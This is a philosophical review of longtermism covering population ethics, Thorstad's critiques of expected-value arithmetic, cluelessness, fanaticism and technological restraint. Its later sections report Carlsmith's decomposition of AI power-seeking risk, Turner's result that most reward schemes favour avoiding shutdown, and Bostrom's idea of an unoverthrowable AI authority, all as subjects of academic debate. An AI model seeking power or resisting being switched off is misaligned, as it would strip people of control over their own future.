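Neutrality is hard to maintain when we rank outcomes, a problem that the economist and philosopher John Broome developed and MacAskill takes up. A couple could have no child, a child with an untreated illness and a welfare of 60, or the same child, treated, with a welfare of 80. If adding a child makes a world neither better nor worse, we might say that the childless world is exactly as good as each of the other two. But then those two are equally good, so it makes no difference whether the child gets treatment, which is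 absurd.

Defenders of neutrality can say that the worlds with and without the child are not equally good but incomparable, as a career in law may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a career in music. Broome replies with what he calls the greediness objection. Consider three worlds:

| World | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Ben doesn't exist |
| B | 100 | 50 |
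| C | 90 | 70 |

C is better than B, because Ben gains more than Ann loses and he is worse off to begin with. B is not worse than A, because adding Ben is neutral. So C can't be worse than A. But C differs from A only in that Ann is worse off, which is bad, and Ben exists, which is neutral. Something bad plus something neutral should be bad, yet here Ben's existence has cancelled Ann's loss.

If neutral changes can cancel bad ones, someone who wants to condemn extinction may be unable to say that it is worse than survival, because extinction combines eight billion deaths with the absence of a vast number of neutral lives. Frick defends neutrality against Broome's objection. Another option is to treat neutrality as a claim about what we have reason to do, rather than about which worlds are better. The couple then has no duty to have a child, but does have a duty to treat any child they have.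 Since this view doesn't rank worlds, these conclusions can't contradict a ranking.

Bad lives are a further problem for neutrality, because almost everyone thinks it is bad to create someone who will be miserable. Suppose the next generation has ten billion people, 99 per cent with a welfare of 50 and 1 per cent with a welfare of −20. If good lives count for nothing and bad ones count in full, the generation's value is 100 million × −20, or minus two billion. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that such people make the world worse when nearly all of them are glad to be alive. Someone who accepts neutrality has to explain why we shouldn't welcome extinction as a way of preventing the bad lives.

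These arguments suggest that neutrality about creating happy people is harder to build into a full theory than it sounds, but they don't prove that creating them is good. The total view also has absurd implications.

### When the rest of the universe counts

Tarsney and Thomas found that the total view has more in common with other theories than it appears to. Total utilitarianism is additive, meaning that each life contributes its own amount to the value of the world whatever else the world contains. In non-additive theories, such as average utilitarianism, the value of a new life depends on everyone else, including past people, animals and any aliens. They use the term "background population" for those who will have existed whatever we choose.

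If N individuals exist with an average welfare of c, and we add n people whose welfare is w, the average rises by

n(w − c) / (n + N).

When N is enormous, the bottom of the fraction is almost the same whatever we do, so the best option is the one with the largest n(w − c). This is the critical-level sum from earlier, with c as the critical level. For example, suppose we must add either 10 people with welfare 2 or 1,000 people with welfare 1.5. If nobody else exists, adding the 10 people gives the higher average. If a million others already exist with welfare 0, the average utilitarian prefers to add the 1,000 people, because they raise the average by about 0.0015 and the 10 people raise it by about 0.00002.

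The real background population is probably very large. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. Even if we count each mammal for much less than a human, in proportion to brain cells and lifespan, the total is equivalent to about 2.3 × 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the present population.

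They compare securing a future of 10¹⁷ people, at a welfare of 2, with raising the welfare of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, an average utilitarian should think securing the future is about twice as valuable. With a background population of 10¹³ people at an average welfare of 0, it is about 4,000 times as valuable. With 10²⁰ people at the same average, it is about 40 million times as valuable, which is almost exactly what a critical-level utilitarian would say.

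An average utilitarian might refuse to count anyone she can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that she would then be improving only her own part of the universe, and that two people with the same theory and the same facts could work against each other. But some will see the result as a reason to give up average utilitarianism, because the theory makes the importance of saving humanity depend on how happy small mammals were 50 million years ago.

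The argument from size therefore still works for average utilitarians, for those who think extra lives have diminishing value, and for several kinds of egalitarian, but the result doesn't guarantee that they should want a large future. If the universe is full of flourishing aliens, c could be high, and adding humans who live less well than the aliens would make things worse. If most of the background consists of wild animals whose lives are slightly bad, c is below zero, and adding people with slightly bad lives could count as an improvement. The repugnant conclusion also returns, because with some background populations an average utilitarian must prefer a huge number of barely tolerable lives to a smaller number of excellent ones.

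Tarsney and Thomas also compare only outcomes. They do not settle how these theories should deal with risk, and they leave person-affecting views for later work. Their result does not affect the arguments of Finneron-Burns, Frick or Scheffler, who never proposed to rank worlds by averages.

### From avoiding extinction to strong longtermism

Every view in the table below gives us reason to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone. Far fewer of them support strong longtermism.

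| What makes extinction bad | Is a larger happy population better? | Support for strong longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| The happy lives it prevents, added up | Yes, without limit | Strong, if we can change the odds |
| The effect on average welfare, with a large background population | Yes, if future people live better than the background average | Possible, but depends on facts nobody knows |
| Harm to people who are alive | No | None from the size of the future |
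| The loss of humanity, valuable in itself | No, once there are enough people to flourish | Weak, since the value doesn't grow with numbers |
| The loss of successors who give our lives a point | No | Weak, and weaker for the distant future |

The non-identity problem also limits Greaves and MacAskill's reply to person-affecting theorists, which relied on AI work. A large population may well exist whatever we do about AI, but our choices will affect which people are in it. On a strict person-affecting view, we can therefore hardly make any of them worse off unless their lives are not worth living. The reply works for those who compare how well future people live regardless of who they are. They can think improving the far future is very important while being neutral about whether anybody exists to enjoy it.

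## Do the expected value calculations hold?

Total utilitarians hold that future lives count in full, that more happy people are better, and that we should maximise expected value. Even if they are right, strong longtermism depends on some arithmetic. Cremer and Kemp point out that calculations in its favour often assume continued technological development, happy future people and the settlement of space. The calculations also tend to multiply a small fall in risk by the size of the whole future, ignoring anything else that could cut that future short. The philosopher David Thorstad, who co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, accepts these moral assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes the multiplication.

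### A future at constant risk

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. We get through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

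At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999v.

Now suppose we can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but can't affect later centuries.

1. The risk this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so our chance of surviving it rises by fr.
2. If we survive, we gain this century, worth v, and then face the same future as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r.
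3. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, which is fv.

The risk per century, r, cancels out of the calculation. Eliminating this century's risk completely would gain us only one extra century in expectation, whatever the value of r. Halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, because when the risk is higher there is more of it to remove, but the future we can expect is shorter.

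If we instead measure risk reductions in percentage points, each point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 5v when it is 0.2 per cent. So the higher we think the risk is, the less each point is worth, which is awkward for anyone who argues for reducing existential risk by stressing how high it is.

If each century contains ten billion lives, 0.05v is still 500 million lives, but that is far from astronomical, and it changes the comparison with bednets. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate was 10¹⁴ future people. At a constant 20 per cent risk per century, surviving this century is worth only 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, 2,000 times fewer. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save 0.05 lives instead of 100, and spending it on pandemics would save 0.00001 instead of 0.02. The same $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives, so AI safety still does better, but only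 by a factor of two.

A constant risk works like a discount rate. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity has an 11 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about two chances in ten billion of lasting ten thousand. Thorstad suggests that critics of longtermism can therefore discount the far future without claiming that later lives matter less. Matthew Rendall notes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that economists already discount for the chance of extinction, though he thinks Thorstad's argument against longtermism fails.

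Later centuries may be better than ours, or bigger. If value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's 20 per cent risk is worth 4.5v instead of 0.1v. If it grows with the cube, as it might if our descendants spread through space in all directions, the figure is 60.5v. But growth raises the figure much more for optimists, who think the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2 per cent a century, cubic growth makes the same proportional cut worth about 75 million v.

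Assuming that we can also affect later centuries does not help much either. If the risk in each century were 20 per cent, cutting it by a tenth in every century would gain only five-ninths of v, while cutting it by nine-tenths would gain 45v.

### The time of perils

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.0001, or 10,000v, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100v. If risk stayed at 20 per cent, the same cut would be worth 0.05v, or 1/2,000 as much.

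Carl Sagan called such a period the time of perils. It has to be short as well as temporary. The table gives Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1 per cent | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
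| 0.01 per cent | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Thorstad compares two people whose risk of dying is 20 per cent a day. One faces this risk for a weekend and can then expect a long, happy life. She should spend nearly everything she has on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to enjoy the time he has.

People who think existential risk is high now usually blame technology, which will presumably become more powerful. If they expect the risk to fall, they need to explain why we will soon get much better at handling technology.

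Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord has in mind virtues of whole civilisations, such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that unity would make governments care about more people, but he thinks this could make survival at most twenty times as important to them, while the fall in risk from 20 to 0.01 per cent is a factor of 2,000. He also doubts that voters would keep a government much more patient than themselves. His argument about unity is hasty, since risk needn't fall in proportion to concern. Governments eradicated smallpox on a modest budget once they had agreed to try. But nobody has shown that engineered pathogens or AI will be as easy to deal with, and Thorstad is right that the appeal to wisdom has few details.

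Greater wealth might also make us safer, as a commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post, expects and as Aschenbrenner and Trammell's growth model implies. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has three objections:

- In that version consumption drives the risk, but the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. The 2024 version gives technology a direct part in raising the risk, so this objection has less force against it.
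- Work on safety can itself be dangerous. A machine that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it.
- The model depends on sensible policy, but each country would rather leave the cost of safety to others, and pessimists themselves complain that almost nobody is paying.

Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural hazards make up very little of the total risk. A colony on Mars wouldn't obviously be safe from an engineered pathogen or a hostile superintelligence. Colonies many light years apart might be safe, since a catastrophe could take years to reach them, but we won't have any for millennia.

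Thorstad leaves aside what may be the most important argument, Bostrom's suggestion that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. An AI that could kill people on several planets could presumably also protect them, if it did what we wanted. This would explain a sudden and lasting fall in risk better than wisdom or wealth does. But it would require an authority that nobody could overthrow, which would itself be an existential catastrophe if it turned out badly. If several AI systems competed instead, the danger might continue.

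The time of perils hypothesis matters even if we aren't sure it is true. Someone who gives its one-century form a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expects a constant 20 per cent risk, should value a point of safety at about 10v. In a forum discussion, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version would, on many assumptions, restore astronomical value. He described his aim as "shedding zeroes", taking a few orders of magnitude off the longtermist's estimate with each objection instead of refuting it all at once. That aim is reasonable, but the concession is large. If a safe future could be worth 10¹² centuries like ours, a one-in-a-million chance of it makes a point of safety worth 10,000v.

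### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

The same model shows what is wrong with some well-known estimates. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines these estimates one by one.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the risk over all of them. In Bostrom's cautious calculation, a cut in risk of 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁸ lives only if it is a cut in the risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, we need

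(1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁸,

which makes r about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6.) That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent that many longtermists fear now, and every later generation would have to keep it there. None of them would suffer more than a tiny part of the loss if they failed, and we have no way of making them comply.

Bostrom could answer that he never meant to control the risk in later centuries. If there's a 1 per cent chance that existential risk falls almost to zero after this century, then cutting this century's risk by one in a million raises the chance of a billion-year future by about 10⁻⁸. So his figure can be right, but only with an assumption about later risk that his calculation leaves out.

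The second mistake is to ignore background risk. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what it would cost to save a year of life by spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years. But people saved from a pandemic may die in some other catastrophe, and spending today may do little about pandemics in the distant future. Thorstad's recalculated costs, in dollars per year of life saved, are as follows.

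| Risk of biological catastrophe per century | Original estimate | With 20 per cent total risk | Same, cutting biological risk this century only | This century only, with 1 per cent total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 per cent | 0.13 to 0.50 | 50 to 200 | 250 to 1,000 | 25 to 50 |
| 0.00016 to 0.008 per cent | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 60,000 to 3.1 million | 3,000 to 150,000 |
| 0.005 to 0.014 per cent | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 35,000 to 100,000 | 1,800 to 5,000 |

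Two figures in the top row correct errors in the working paper, which gives $5.00 instead of $0.50 and $13 instead of $25. Thorstad's benchmark is about $100 per year of life, roughly what the best global health charities achieve. Only one entry in the last two columns beats it, the one that combines a high biological risk with a low total risk.

These corrections are large, but they rely on the danger never passing. If the time of perils ends with this century and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent a century, a civilisation can expect to last about 10,000 centuries. That is the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, so the corrected estimates would match their original ones almost exactly. Critics who use the table and longtermists who use the original estimates therefore both need a reason for their view on whether the danger will pass.

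The third mistake is to assume that the population will grow to fill whatever space is available. MacAskill pictures the future as five million stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. Demographers expect far fewer people. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 now, with 1.8 in the United States and 1.1 in South Korea. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people, or two to three of MacAskill's stick figures, will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens.

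Thorstad doubts that groups with many children will eventually make up most of the population, because fertility is falling even in those groups and children don't reliably copy their parents' views about family size. He also doubts that better technology will reverse the decline in fertility, since washing machines and disposable nappies made it easier to raise children but didn't lead people to have more of them.

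These are good reasons to expect a smaller population over the next few centuries, but they are weak evidence about the next million years. In a forum thread, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David…*, a commenter argued that low fertility isn't stable, because selection will probably raise it at some point, and that many people want to create digital minds in vast numbers. Thorstad himself says that digital populations designed to expand might come much closer to filling the available space than humans would. The expected population is also very sensitive to large possibilities, even unlikely ones. If there is a 99 per cent chance of 30 billion more people and a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁶, we should expect about 10¹⁴.

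### How fast does our influence fade?

Even if the future is enormous, we may be unable to predict how our actions will affect it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates how much this matters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political predictions got closer to chance as they looked five years ahead, though they stayed somewhat better than it. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead, so we can't measure how accurate such forecasts are.

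Tarsney imagines a foundation with $1 million to spend. It could buy vitamin A supplements, which would save about 333 lives, equivalent to 10,000 years of healthy life. Or it could try to raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The second option does good only for as long as it makes a difference. A later catastrophe might wipe out the civilisation we saved. Or, if we had gone extinct, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken our place. Either event would end the benefit, and Tarsney assumes that such events have the same probability every year.

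He deliberately makes his other assumptions unfavorable to longtermism, as Thornley explains. For example, he assumes that the $1 million raises our chance of surviving the thousand years by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Whether the money still does more good than the vitamins depends on how quickly its effect fades.

| What humanity does after a thousand years | Existential risk beats vitamin A if the chance of cancellation is below |
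|---|---|
| Settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light | 1.3 per cent a century |
| Spends a thousand years on each planet before moving on | 0.15 per cent a century |
| Stays on Earth | About one in a million a century |

The first row is Tarsney's calculation. The second is a variation by Thorstad, who thinks colonists would leave a planet only once it became crowded. The third uses the same figures but excludes settlement of other stars.

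In the first two rows, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so a rate of cancellation ten times lower makes the future about 10,000 times as valuable. Even if we are 99 per cent sure that the rate is too high for longtermism, a 1 per cent chance that it is a tenth of the threshold makes the second option a hundred times as good as the vitamins. This is why Tarsney finds that longtermism looks robust if we maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world the case for it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

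Much also depends on how far a given sum reduces the risk. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by as much as it lowers the chance of catastrophe in Shulman and Thornley's package, the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ would become about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Spending on existential risk would then do more expected good than spending on vitamin A, even if humanity never left Earth and the chance of cancellation were as high as 14 per cent a century.

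### Washing out and cluelessness

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that expected value calculations can't extend a billion years ahead, because we can't be justified in believing that anything we can do now will have more than a negligible good influence on a future that distant. One reason is that probabilities compound. If an effect has a 99 per cent chance of lasting through each million years, it has about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a billion. Another is that we can't tell which actions would help. For all we know, a nuclear war might teach the survivors a lesson that protects their descendants for ever.

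He adds that every action has some chance of infinitely many good and bad effects, which would swamp any finite benefit. This argument proves too much, since it would also stop us from comparing buying bednets with burning the money.

The compounding argument is better, but it applies unevenly, because good laws and good values can fade, whereas extinction is permanent. If we prevent extinction, our survival may not last, so we still need to ask how high the later risk will be. Strong longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill define it, also requires only benefits more than a century away. Schwitzgebel's conclusion about the billion-year future would not rule out those benefits, but it would remove most of the people counted in the larger estimates.

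*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. In simple cluelessness, you have no more reason to expect a good outcome than a bad one, so you can let the possibilities cancel out. For example, driving to the shops may delay somebody by a few seconds and so change which child they conceive, and that child might become a tyrant or a great doctor. In complex cluelessness, you have real reasons on both sides and can't weigh them. Research that makes AI safer might prevent a disaster, or it might make AI more useful and make the disaster happen sooner.

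Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) examines how we should choose when our evidence allows a range of probabilities instead of one. Suppose that a $1 million grant for AI safety saves a million lives in expectation at one end of the range and causes a million deaths in expectation at the other, while the same sum spent on bednets saves 250 lives. If an option is forbidden only when another is better on every reasonable set of probabilities, we may choose either. This counts against strong longtermism, on which the grant is clearly better, but it doesn't favour bednets. Saving a child's life also has unpredictable effects on population, economic growth and politics, so Mogensen's argument could undermine the rankings of ordinary charities too.

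Longtermists hope that work on extinction avoids the problem, because we can identify some of the dangers and be fairly confident that surviving them is good. The case is strongest for asteroids. In the forum thread on Thorstad's work, a commenter argued that we can give any spare dollar to asteroid monitoring, whose effects are unusually predictable, so longtermism holds for decisions about where to donate even if the long-term effects of nearly everything else wash out. Another replied that asteroid monitoring may already be fully funded, and that it protects a much smaller expected future if AI is likely to kill us first.

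Thorstad also argues that if experts overlooked these three factors, each of which changes the answer by orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others. Those others could raise the estimates as well as lower them, and a critic of longtermism is more likely to have looked for factors that lower them. Even so, the history of these calculations is a good reason to doubt that any of them is very precise.

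### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Yudkowsky named the problem of Pascal's mugging after Pascal's argument for believing in God. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to give you extra days of happy life. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion, so he offers you a thousand quadrillion days. The expected value of his offer is then a thousand days, which is worth more than your wallet. However small a probability you choose, he can promise enough days to outweigh it.

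Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if, for any good outcome you could have for certain and any probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some much larger prize above the certain outcome. Maximising expected total well-being is fanatical, and many people think this refutes it.

Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) by showing what we must accept to reject it. A 99 per cent chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a 98 per cent chance of saving a hundred seems better still. Each step lowers the probability by a hundredth of its value and multiplies the number of lives by ten. After about 2,300 steps, the gamble has a one in ten billion chance of saving 10²³⁰⁰ lives. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who disagrees has to say either that some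 step was not an improvement, though it hardly changed the probability and multiplied the lives by ten, or that a long series of improvements can leave us worse off.

One of the two main responses to this problem is to ignore very small probabilities, say those below one in a million. But if a power station has a million separate faults, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a meltdown, managers who ignore each fault ignore a total risk of nearly 10 per cent. They could add the risks together first, but then they would need a rule for which risks belong together, and a longtermist could add up small risks too.

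The other way out is to cap how much value there can be, which limits what the mugger can offer. But an extra life is then worth less when the world already contains a lot of good. Whether to take a gamble today could therefore depend on how many people were happy in some ancient civilisation, although nothing we do can affect them. Average utilitarianism has the same problem, because its verdicts can depend on how happy prehistoric mammals were.

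Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it, without claiming that it is attractive. But longtermists seldom accept all of its implications. A consistent fanatic can't stop at existential risk, because there is always a stranger possibility with a smaller chance and a larger payoff. Thorstad notes that some of those payoffs may be infinite, and nobody has a settled theory of how to handle them. A person who funds pandemic research but ignores the mugger is already using some limit, and finds it as hard as everyone else to say where it lies.

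### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations need an estimate of the risk itself. Researchers have no past human extinctions to count, so they rely on expert judgement, extrapolation from smaller disasters, or chains of guesses. These methods give very different results. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three to estimate biological risk, and their figures ranged from 0.00016 per cent to 2 per cent a century, a more than 12,000-fold difference. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent, while the median among forecasters with a strong record on short-term questions was 1 per cent. The two groups' estimates hardly moved closer after months of debate.

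AI contributes most to Ord's total. The best-known attempt to break that risk into parts comes from Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on it for Open Philanthropy in 2021. He estimated the probability of six claims about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals: 65 per cent.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
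3. It is much harder to build systems with the right goals than ones that merely look good enough to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some of the flawed systems seek power over people in high-impact ways: 65 per cent.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power: 40 per cent.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

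*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) criticizes the reasoning behind the third and fourth claims, which relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad replies that to establish catastrophe, the argument has to show not only that power is useful, but that many AI systems would want it so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Money, for example, would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

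Some researchers have tried to prove a version of the claim mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a simple model, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. Being switched off closes every option, so most reward schemes favour avoiding it. Thorstad responds by imagining "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward schemes favour going there. Then either we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or we can't learn much about what a real system will do by counting reward schemes. The second seems much more likely, because developers don't pick reward schemes at random.

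Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it answered no for the right reasons. Much more capable systems have since replaced it. A system's answer to a question is also poor evidence of how it will act when given a goal, tools and hours to work unsupervised.

A danger isn't unlikely just because an argument for it is unsound. Suppose Thorstad's objections persuade us to cut Carlsmith's third and fourth figures to 10 per cent each. The total falls from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, a large enough drop to change how we rank AI against other problems. But 0.2 per cent is still twice the minimum that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, and it is too high to call Pascalian, since people insure their houses against less likely events.

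Longtermists can say that the Pascal's mugging objection has little bearing on their work. A single donor shifts the odds by only a few billionths, but many people together can change the result, as in voting. This makes their work different from a project that would almost certainly fail even if everyone joined in.

The reply works for AI and pandemics if the estimates are even roughly right, and it doesn't depend on a time of perils. For the same reason, it doesn't establish strong longtermism. Shulman and Thornley showed that a substantial risk can justify a great deal of spending for the sake of people alive now. Justifying more than that for the sake of the far future requires some confidence that later centuries will be far safer than this one.

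## Can dangerous technology be stopped or slowed?

Later centuries would be much safer if people could agree not to build the most dangerous technologies. Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers who blame emerging technology for most of the risk so rarely look for ways to stop that technology. They suspect the reason is technological determinism, the view that social choices hardly alter how technology develops. If that view is right, it matters less who chooses to build a dangerous technology, because somebody will build it anyway.

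### Why control might be limited

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) defends his technological completion conjecture, that humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability unless research stops. He argues that funding decisions affect only the timing, because progress elsewhere makes a neglected capability easier to develop until even a tiny effort is enough.

DNA synthesis shows how this could happen. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the cost of synthesis has halved about every 15 months. At that rate, DNA that costs $10 million today would cost about $40,000 in ten years. A ban would at first have to restrain a few rich laboratories, but eventually thousands of people.

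Bostrom claims less than his critics sometimes suggest. He says the conjecture would be false if some capability were too difficult ever to develop, or if people could develop it but never did. He adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it, and that if history ran again there might be no Industrial Revolution. The conjecture also has no time limit, so a ban that lasted 300 years would be consistent with it, and would matter a great deal to the people living then.

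Allan Dafoe uses the term "military-economic adaptationism" for one reason people might be unable to refuse a technology. States and firms compete, and those that turn down a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, so eventually most of the survivors have it, whether or not anybody wanted it. Japan, for example, kept most foreigners out for two centuries, but after American steam warships arrived in 1853, it rebuilt its army and navy on Western lines within a few decades. Dafoe thinks scale matters, since a great power has much less freedom to ignore its rivals' weapons for a century than a town has to keep out cars.

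Cremer and Kemp doubt that competition explains so much. They point out that people used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. But Dafoe's argument is about what happens once a rival has shown that a technology gives it an advantage, and nobody had yet shown this for steam engines.

### Steering instead of stopping

Researchers who accept these arguments usually recommend differential technological development, so that protective technologies arrive before the dangers they protect against. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and the defence against it in 25, and each year between the two carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk over the gap is about 5 per cent. Bringing the defence forward by five years or delaying the danger by five years would remove that risk, and both are consistent with Bostrom's conjecture.

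Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell, years or decades ahead, which technologies will be dangerous. Technologies also depend on one another, so regulators would have to adjust the pace of many of them worldwide. Cremer and Kemp ask why this should be easier than banning the most dangerous ones.

Defenders have a good answer for the half of the policy that promotes protective technology. A charity can pay for better vaccines without anyone else's permission, whereas a single government or laboratory can defeat a ban. But slowing down a dangerous technology requires the same cooperation as a ban, and the parties also have to agree on how much to slow it. A total ban is simpler to enforce in one respect, because any work at all violates it.

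Bostrom's definition of existential risk gave him another reason not to abandon all technology permanently, but that reason doesn't apply to banning one kind of weapon or to a ten-year delay. Cremer and Kemp also find the determinist view ironic. Longtermists fear "lock-in", in which humanity loses the power to choose its future, but if we can't avoid building dangerous technologies, we have already lost that power.

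### The record of restraint

Governments and scientists have tried to hold back several technologies. The table compares six attempts by how much someone could gain by going ahead, how easily others could detect it, and what happened.

| Technology | Gain from going ahead | Ease of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping bombs from the air (banned in 1899 for five years) | Very large | Easy | Failed |
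| Changing the weather as a weapon (convention of 1976) | Small | Hard, unless the effects are large | No known use in war since |
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Moderate, since a DNA test would reveal a clone | No confirmed birth |
| Biological weapons (convention of 1972) | Moderate | Very hard | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Nuclear weapons (treaty of 1968) | Very large | Fairly easy | Nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than people feared |
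| Mirror life (scientists' appeal of 2024) | Small | Fairly easy while few laboratories have the skills | Too early to say |

Cremer and Kemp's own example is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. Cremer and Kemp say the convention that followed seems to have curtailed further research, but it covers only hostile uses, and several countries still seed clouds to help farmers. The armed forces also gave up very little, because extra rain is hard to aim or to tell apart from rain that would have fallen anyway. Dafoe's theory is about technologies that give a strong advantage, so this case hardly tests it.

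Human cloning is a slightly more informative case. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, so cloning a human may well be possible. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, though the United Nations managed only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Few people want a clone, animal clones often die young, and no government worries about falling behind. Scientists also care about their reputations, but that doesn't deter all of them. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, against the advice of most of his field. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and his work didn't start an industry.

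Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries that had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. They say such weapons have since become taboo, though some states still work on them. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons and good reason to keep poorer countries from acquiring a cheap substitute. The secret Soviet programme had no inspectors to stop it and grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because a plant that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines.

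Treaties between states also do little to stop small groups. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. It had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people now have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens. If three groups could build something dangerous, and each had a 5 per cent chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). With 20 groups, it is about 64 per cent.

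This is a good reason to act early, as the scientists worried about mirror life have done. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems and viruses recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might not stop it from spreading. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such an organism, argued in *Science* that nobody should create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without making a living cell, so the scientists are asking people to give up very little.

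Nuclear weapons are the best evidence against a simple version of Dafoe's theory. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, although many others have the money and skills to build them. Producing the material for a bomb usually takes large plants that are hard to hide, and international inspectors visit the declared ones. The United States also promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which gave them less need for their own bombs, and it pressed Taiwan and South Korea to end their programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the great powers that did most to stop the spread kept theirs.

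The ban on bombing from the air shows that a ban can fail even when violations are obvious. By 1907 aircraft looked far more useful than they had in 1899, and several great powers refused to renew the ban. Four years later, Italy dropped bombs on Libya.

### What gets onto the list

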